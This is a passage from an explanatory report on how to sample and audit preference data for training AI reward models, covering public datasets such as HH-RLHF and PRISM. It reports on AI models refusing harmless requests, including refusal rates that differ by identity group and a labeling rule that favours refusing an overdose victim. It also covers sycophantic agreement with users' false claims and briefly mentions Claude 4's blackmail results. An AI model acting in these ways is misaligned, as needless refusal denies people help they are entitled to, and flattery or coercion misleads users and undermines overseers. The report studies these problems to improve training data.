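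A less extreme imbalance can have a similar effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian model whose developers added many harmful prompts without adding general ones. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the team added more examples like these. These early checks used only 34 harmless prompts and 16 harmful ones. In a later scan of different mixtures, safety held up with as much as about 30% harmless data but declined from 40% onward, while needless refusals kept falling until 50%.

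More safety data doesn't always improve safety either. *DataRx* (2026) tested mixing different amounts of it into training on maths problems. A small amount of one safety dataset greatly reduced harmful responses, but adding more sometimes increased them again. With a noisier dataset, safety got worse as its share grew. Models that became safer generally also refused more harmless prompts. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports shrinking safety gains and rising refusals as the number of safety examples grew.

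*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes a test that combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from 17% to 50%. Adding more general data better preserved the model's other abilities but reduced the safety gains.

These experiments mostly trained models on example responses, so the best shares for human comparisons could differ. Not all critical prompts are harmful requests. Someone who has taken an overdose needs help, and a model that refuses to discuss it has failed. Oversampling such prompts could lead a model to respond with needless alarm.

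### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Oversampling can make a topic look much more dangerous than it is. Suppose 50,000 turns in the invented log mention a medicine, and 500 of them are critical. The plan calls for labeling all 500 critical turns but only about 30 of the 49,500 routine ones. In the dataset, 94% of prompts that mention a medicine are critical, compared with 1% in real use. A reward model could score well on the training data by treating every such prompt as critical, but it would be wrong about 99% of them in real use.

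Sampling weights would restore the right proportions, but the 30 routine prompts would then have to represent 49,500 turns. Labeling another 500 routine prompts that mention medicines is better. A mention of medicines alone then predicts an emergency only half the time, so the reward model has to use other details, such as how much the person took. If these prompts are sampled from the log with known inclusion probabilities, the developer can still use them in weighted estimates.

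*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this approach. It attributes needless refusals to cues that models learn from harmful training prompts, and proposes adding harmless data with the same cues. In one comparison, this markedly reduced needless refusals while the success rate of attacks still fell from 84.6% to 9.7%. Harmless data that were less similar to the cues led to noticeably more refusals, but attacks also succeeded less often. Even closely matched prompts may therefore reduce safety somewhat, so developers have to measure both needless refusals and successful attacks.

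It isn't clear how many matched prompts a dataset needs. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) searched over 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples for reducing needless refusals, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each. The training recipe in *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset for reducing needless refusals, combines 1,300 of its examples with 12,000 general ones. Equal numbers of harmful and matched harmless prompts seem a reasonable starting point, with general data added separately.

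### A rule for each aim

To estimate the average failure rate in ordinary use, a developer should use only prompts with known inclusion probabilities, weight each prompt by the inverse of that probability, and report the effective sample size with the estimate.

For training, developers should by default oversample high-stakes prompts, add matched harmless ones, and leave out the sampling weights. They can check this choice by training a second reward model with the weights and comparing the two models on held-out prompts from each stratum. If the models disagree on a stratum, the reward model may be relying on a crude cue there, and adding more matched prompts would be a better first fix than new weights.

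A developer trying to discover unknown failures does not need weights. The developer should count the distinct kinds of failure found, not the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Logged turns that match these failures can then be included in later weighted estimates.

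## What existing preference datasets cover

A developer can check which situations existing preference data cover before paying for new labels. The number of comparisons is a poor guide to coverage, because a dataset of 200,000 comparisons could include thousands of emergencies or none, depending on who wrote the prompts and which ones the project discarded.

### Auditing a dataset

An audit can follow five steps:

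1. Establish the sampling frame and the selection rule: who wrote the prompts, when they wrote them, and what the project removed before and after labelling.
2. Classify the prompts by stakes, subject, language, length and tool use, without looking at the responses.
3. Count the distinct prompts in each group as well as calculating the group's share. Half a percent is 5 prompts in a dataset of 1,000 and 5,000 prompts in a dataset of a million.
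4. Compare the groups with real use of the product. A critical group that matches its real share is usually still too small, so the counts matter here too.
5. Withhold one group, train a reward model on everything else, and test it on the withheld prompts.

The last step measures how well training on other subjects carries over to the rare one. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons about self-harm. The auditor keeps 300 for testing and trains two reward models on the dataset's other subjects, adding the remaining 700 self-harm comparisons to the first and 700 extra comparisons on other subjects to the second. If the first model matches annotators' choices on 90% of the test comparisons and the second on only 70%, the rest of the dataset is a poor substitute for self-harm prompts. If both score about 90%, more self-harm labels may add little. With 300 test comparisons, these figures have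 margins of error of three to five percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful.

The auditor also has to withhold closely related groups. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) sorts a safety dataset into 19 kinds of harm and reports a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime. Withholding only one of these would leave many similar prompts in the training data.

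### Estimating what a random sample missed

An auditor can classify only the prompts that a dataset contains. If the dataset is a random sample of real use, the auditor can estimate what share of real use belongs to kinds of prompt missing from the sample, using a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, which built on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose kind k makes up a share p_k of traffic, and a developer draws n prompts at random. The chance that kind k turns up exactly once is n · p_k · (1 − p_k)^(n−1). Let N₁ be the number of kinds that turn up exactly once. Adding the chances for all kinds and dividing by n gives

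E[N₁] / n = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^(n−1)

The factor (1 − p_k)^(n−1) is also the chance that n − 1 draws miss kind k. The right-hand side is therefore the expected share of traffic that n − 1 draws leave unseen. One extra draw hardly matters in a large sample, so N₁/n estimates the share left unseen after all n draws.

If a developer groups 20,000 random prompts into clusters of similar ones, and 400 clusters contain a single prompt, then about 2% (400/20,000) of further random prompts should belong to clusters that the sample missed. The formula doesn't measure how dangerous those prompts are. The critical prompts in the invented log make up only 0.01% of traffic, so all of them could fall within the unseen 2%, which is 200 times as large.

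The estimated unseen share also depends on how finely the developer divides the prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used an algorithm that put 70% of its opening prompts into 22 topic clusters and left 30% as outliers. Treating each outlier as its own cluster would give an unseen share of 30%, and ignoring the outliers would give zero. For preference data, a sensible rule is to put two prompts in the same cluster only if they call for the same kind of response.

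The formula fails for curated data because it assumes random draws. If a project takes ten prompts from each of 2,000 categories, no category turns up exactly once, so the estimate is zero no matter how many situations the category list omits. Removing near-duplicates inflates the estimate, because a common request that 50 people phrased in similar ways is reduced to one prompt and looks rare. A developer who sampled at random within strata can still apply the formula to each stratum separately.

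### Where public datasets get their prompts

Crowdworkers made up the prompts for HH-RLHF while chatting with a model, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of the dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset for which NVIDIA took prompts from real conversations, as well as that dataset's predecessors. Annotators in five countries wrote many of the prompts for Meta's Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) analyses seven datasets, including the preference mix for Tülu 3, a family of open models.

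| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | How the project chose them | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers | Workers either asked for help or tried to provoke harm | Chehbouni and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Users and language models | From earlier collections | Wang and colleagues |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 paid participants | Two conversations each on anything, on values and on a controversy | Kirk and colleagues |
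| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | Mostly language models | By kind of harm, from minor to severe | Ji and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 mix (2024) | Mixed sources | As a blend for training one model family | Movva and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Chatbot users | Stratified by topic and complexity, or by language, without unsafe prompts | Wang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Researchers and annotators | Preset and free opening prompts, then free replies | Zhang and colleagues |

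The five datasets with the fullest descriptions differ just as much in size and content:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Languages | Turns | Treatment of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | English | Several | About 27% of the data come from attempts to provoke harm |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 99% English | 3.4 on average | Disputed questions, not emergencies |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 | English | One | 19 categories and three levels of severity |
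| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | English and 13 others | 3.5 on average before the response | Unsafe prompts removed |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 66% not English | 2 to 4 | Differences in values, not harm |

The number of comparisons in a dataset overstates the variety of its prompts, because repeated labels on the same prompt add no new situations. PKU-SafeRLHF has 166,800 comparisons but only 44,600 prompts. In Community Alignment, about 2,600 prompts have at least ten annotators each, so they account for at least 11% of the comparisons.

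Tool use is the clearest gap. All five datasets consist of questions or text chats, so annotators never compare a response that deletes a customer's records with one that asks first. Li, Tu and colleagues built 30,000 pairs for ToolRM that do involve tools, but their selection rule favoured complex calls over dangerous ones.

HelpSteer3-Preference shows how ordinary quality control can remove high-stakes prompts. It first filtered out prompts and responses with harmful or illegal content. After labelling, it dropped every prompt for which at least one annotator had marked neither response as valid, and every prompt on which even the three closest annotators differed widely. These rules are reasonable for a dataset about general helpfulness, and the remaining labels are very consistent. But the rules applied after labelling remove prompts that every model handles badly and prompts that divide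 the experts, and a developer may need both.

PKU-SafeRLHF has many dangerous requests, about 78% of them written by two language models, but its severity levels are a poor measure of stakes. Ji and colleagues generally reserve the highest level for widespread, long-lasting harm to groups. Serious harm to one person usually counts as moderate, so a fatal answer about an overdose could be placed in the middle level. The levels also apply to a question and its answer together, not to the question alone. A classifier that the team trained on these labels found 64% of the severe pairs, so an auditor who relied on it would miss more than a third of them.

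How well a dataset matches real use depends on the product. Code makes up 22% of HelpSteer3-Preference, which is several times the share of technical help in ChatGPT's consumer traffic in mid-2025 but about half the share of software development in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. The categories don't match exactly, but a developer of a coding agent and a developer of a companion app would reach opposite conclusions about whether this dataset needs more code.

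### Old datasets still in use

The older datasets are partly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues class HH-RLHF as first-generation data, with simple prompts, relatively weak models and limited quality control. UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of human annotators and has only English prompts. A comparison between two responses from 2022 may be of very little use for training a current reward model, because a current policy would produce neither response.

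Developers still reuse prompts from older datasets, however. Amazon's 2026 recipe for *Rufus-Air* reused the HH-RLHF prompts, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* built on UltraFeedback the same year. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes reward models trained on preference-700K, a 2024 blend of about 700,000 comparisons. A gap in an early dataset can therefore persist for years in later models, even though their developers did not choose it.

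Researchers have also used HH-RLHF well beyond its original purpose. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on it and surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the work behind it. Fewer than half of those papers were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for optimizing on human preferences, or cited the work as background.

### What HH-RLHF's harmless half contains

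Crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful responses for HH-RLHF received no definition of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped their prompts into ten topics, including racist language, theft, pranks, privacy, drugs, and an "irrelevant" group for prompts that could hardly provoke anything. The dataset gives questions about violent crimes the same weight as a question about what the model would spell in alphabet soup. No topic is specific to medical emergencies or users in crisis, though the larger groups may include a few such prompts.

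The team then checked the responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They read 400 conversations to work out categories, and labelled a random 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 harmless-preference conversations by hand:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused or explained the problem with the request.
- 44.5% were unhelpful, because the model misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense.
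- 43.7% were harmful, and won only because the alternative was worse.

Only about 5,000 of the 42,000 conversations (12%) therefore have a preferred response that a developer would want to imitate. One person labelled each conversation, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat uncertain, but labelling errors could not plausibly hide a majority. The comparisons can still teach a reward model that one bad response is worse than another, but they contain far less evidence about what a good response looks like.

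The audit also found that topic and harm were confounded. The helpful and harmless parts shared almost no topics, and prompts in the helpful part were often about cooking, history or holidays. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. A model could learn to treat certain groups of people as a dangerous subject.

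To test that, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models with DPO on the full dataset and on a version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms. They then counted refusals on XSTest, a test with unsafe prompts and with safe prompts that resemble them:

| Model | Safe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, terms removed | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, terms removed |
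|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Models trained only on the helpful part refused almost nothing of either kind. A second test put each of the 50 terms into the same set of prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts mentioning African Americans and 88% of those mentioning Hispanic people, but only 20% of those mentioning older people. Removing the identity terms from the training data lowered refusals for almost every group.

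The differences between groups are strong evidence of a learned association, because only the identity term changed. The table is weaker evidence, because needless refusals fell for only two of the three models, while refusals of unsafe prompts fell for all three. Removing prompts with those terms also shrank the dataset and took out many truly racist requests, and the team didn't train a comparison version with an equal number of random prompts removed. The team counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the count included responses in which the model apologised for not understanding. The models date from 2019 to 2023, and the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

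### When datasets reward opposite behaviour

Even with the right prompts, a dataset's labels can train a model to behave badly. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find such patterns without deciding beforehand what to look for. They represent each response as a list of numbers, subtract one response's list from the other's, and train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. They then use a language model to name each feature and a regression to estimate how much it changes a response's chance of being preferred, allowing for length.

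Across seven datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. They also showed that some datasets contradict each other. In HH-RLHF, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' responses, refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of those refusals were correct, and the responses that beat them were often unsafe. Developers who combine such datasets train the reward model on contradictory preferences about the same kind of prompt.

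The team reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which this feature was strongest and retrained a three-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Changes in its results on other subjects were within the margin of error. A small number of labels therefore had a large effect on one group of prompts. The experiment covers only the reward model, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

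Some preferences that are harmless on the prompts that produced them are risky on others. In HH-RLHF, responses that gave direct advice won 7 percentage points more often than those that asked a clarifying question. This preference makes sense for a recipe, but the right response to someone who wants another painkiller after drinking starts by asking how much they have had. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, apparently because the prompts were unrelated to it. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might also penalize sustainability on prompts where it matters. Such a dataset needs prompts for which the usual preference is wrong, and an auditor can find the missing ones by asking, for each feature that strongly affects preference, when that preference should be reversed.

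### Agreement with users at low and high stakes

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, split three datasets by stakes, which few audits have done. They wanted to know whether human feedback rewards sycophancy. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset, kept those in which the user made a claim, and had a language model rate how strongly each response agreed, on a seven-point scale. Their measure is how often the preferred response agreed more than the other one, minus how often it agreed less:

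| Dataset | All prompts | Low stakes | High stakes | False moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +12.5% | +2.9% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | +8.6% | +7.8% | +16.3% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +1.0% | +1.8% | −2.3% |

Averaged over all prompts, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena show a similar preference for agreement. On high-stakes prompts, that preference nearly disappears in HH-RLHF and doubles in Chatbot Arena. An auditor who looked only at the average could easily choose the wrong dataset for a model that advises people in trouble.

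Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault, and the last column is a better measure of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how each project asked for judgements. Chatbot Arena's voters chose between responses to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user. The prompts and the people also differed, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

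The ratings seem reliable overall, since the automated grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples. Figures for the narrowest groups are less certain, because the study reported any group with more than 100 comparisons. For a group just above that threshold, a figure in the last column could be off by 10 to 15 points through chance alone. An error that size would not explain the gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, but it could easily explain why the −2.3% is negative.

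### Prompts with responses that are too alike

Coverage also depends on whether the two responses differ in a way that matters. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping PRISM's prompts and changing only the responses. One version used independent samples from a single Llama model, and another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For a third, they instructed one Llama model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. An AI judge then chose the response closer to a given set of values, such as traditional or secular ones.

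The team trained models on each version with several methods. Models trained on independently sampled responses, even from 21 models, followed the chosen values hardly better than the originals. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. The team deliberately used the same AI judge to label the data and score the results. Errors by the judge would affect every version, so the contrast between versions remains informative.

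When models wrote four independent responses to everyday prompts, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values. In the other sets, annotators could not choose such a response. Similarly, if both responses to an emergency make the same mistake, annotators cannot choose one that avoids it. An auditor should therefore count the critical prompts on which the responses differ in safety and report that number beside the total.

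Movva and colleagues found the same contrast in the finished datasets. PRISM's responses differ mainly in style and in whether they answer, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as luxury versus budget travel. Neither dataset is better in general, but a developer who wants to teach a model when to refuse would learn more from the variation in PRISM.

### An audit of automated safety labels

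Many newer labels come from AI models. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a method meant to make such labels easier to inspect. A language model answers ten fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the answers into one of five verdicts, from "helpful compliance" down to "harmful compliance", and the response with the better verdict is labeled as preferred. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored answers without running the model again.

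They compared the model's answers with those of human raters on 200 prompts. The model produced usable output for 192, and all eight failures were on harmful prompts about self-harm. Although the overall failure rate was only 4%, a pipeline that silently skipped those prompts would lose them from the group where prompts are scarcest. An auditor should report such losses separately for each stratum.

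The written rules also reveal a worse problem. If the topic is self-harm and the user asks for steps to follow, the rules treat any informative answer as harmful compliance and a refusal as justified. If someone who has taken an overdose asks what to do, step by step, correct emergency instructions would therefore lose to a refusal. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that their questions can't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe and useful answer, and stress that a reproducible label isn't necessarily a correct one. This mistake would be much harder to trace with an ordinary AI judge.

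Training a model with DPO on 465 pairs had a modest effect. Averaged over five runs, the model's refusal rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on toxic prompts. These averages don't show how the model handled self-harm prompts.

### What developers disclose about their prompts

Outsiders can audit only the documentation of the datasets behind commercial models. OpenAI's 2022 documentation for InstructGPT set a high standard by describing the source of the prompts, the limit on prompts per user and the filters. Chalkidis found no further information about prompt selection for GPT-4 or the later GPT models he surveyed, up to GPT-5.

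In the other early accounts, annotators made up prompts on the spot. Anthropic's crowdworkers did this for the work that preceded Claude, and Meta's annotators did it for Llama 2, whose dataset had about 1.4 million comparisons. So neither project had a pool of prompts to sample from.

Later descriptions are vague. Google wrote that its prompts for Gemini 1.5 aimed for "coverage of safety policies and use cases". Meta mentioned experimenting with the ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpful examples for Llama 3, and using classifiers to pick high-quality prompts for Llama 4. Chalkidis found nothing on the subject for Google's Gemma models. Alibaba gave the most specific rule. For Qwen 2, it tagged a large pool of instructions and chose among them by diversity, richness of meaning, complexity and completeness of intent. It is unclear from the report whether that rule applied to preference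 data, and the criteria don't include the potential harm of a bad response.

Chalkidis also graded how much each project disclosed. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published detailed accounts, all for early models, and later releases came with less detail or none. He suggests several reasons besides secrecy, including a shift in focus to reasoning and agents, and heavier use of AI feedback.

### Known gaps and missing documentation

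A lack of published information about a dataset doesn't show that the dataset has a gap. OpenAI, for example, may have labelled thousands of emergencies for GPT-5 without reporting it. There is evidence of gaps in HH-RLHF, where auditors counted the acceptable responses, and in HelpSteer3-Preference, whose paper describes removing unsafe prompts. The gap in Claude 4's chat-only alignment data was undocumented until 2026, when Anthropic published its explanation of the blackmail results.

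Some public datasets, such as UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mix, have no stakes labels, but anyone can download their prompts and classify them to count the critical ones. Only the developer of a private dataset can do this count.

A short record would make most of this guesswork unnecessary. For an invented dataset of 20,000 comparisons, it might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
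| Frame and dates | 10 million turns from January to March, excluding users who opted out |
| Selection rule | All 800 turns that the classifier and reviewers marked critical, plus random samples of 13,200 sensitive and 6,000 routine turns |
| How the project judged stakes | Written definition, with estimated recall of 80% for critical turns |
| Removals, by stratum | 40 critical comparisons, because neither response was acceptable |
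| Languages, length and tools | 85% English, up to 30 earlier turns, no tool definitions |
| Source of the responses | Two of three models, chosen at random for each prompt |
| Useful contrast | Responses differed in safety on 310 critical prompts |
| Judges | Three clinicians for each critical prompt, one annotator for the rest |
| Withheld groups | All overdose messages, for testing only |
| Known exclusions | Business customers and users under 18 |

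Existing descriptions most often lack the lines on removals and useful contrast. In this example, those lines show that a reward model can learn to prefer a safe response from only 310 of the dataset's 800 critical prompts. The record contains rules and counts but no user messages, so a developer could publish it even if the prompts have to stay private.
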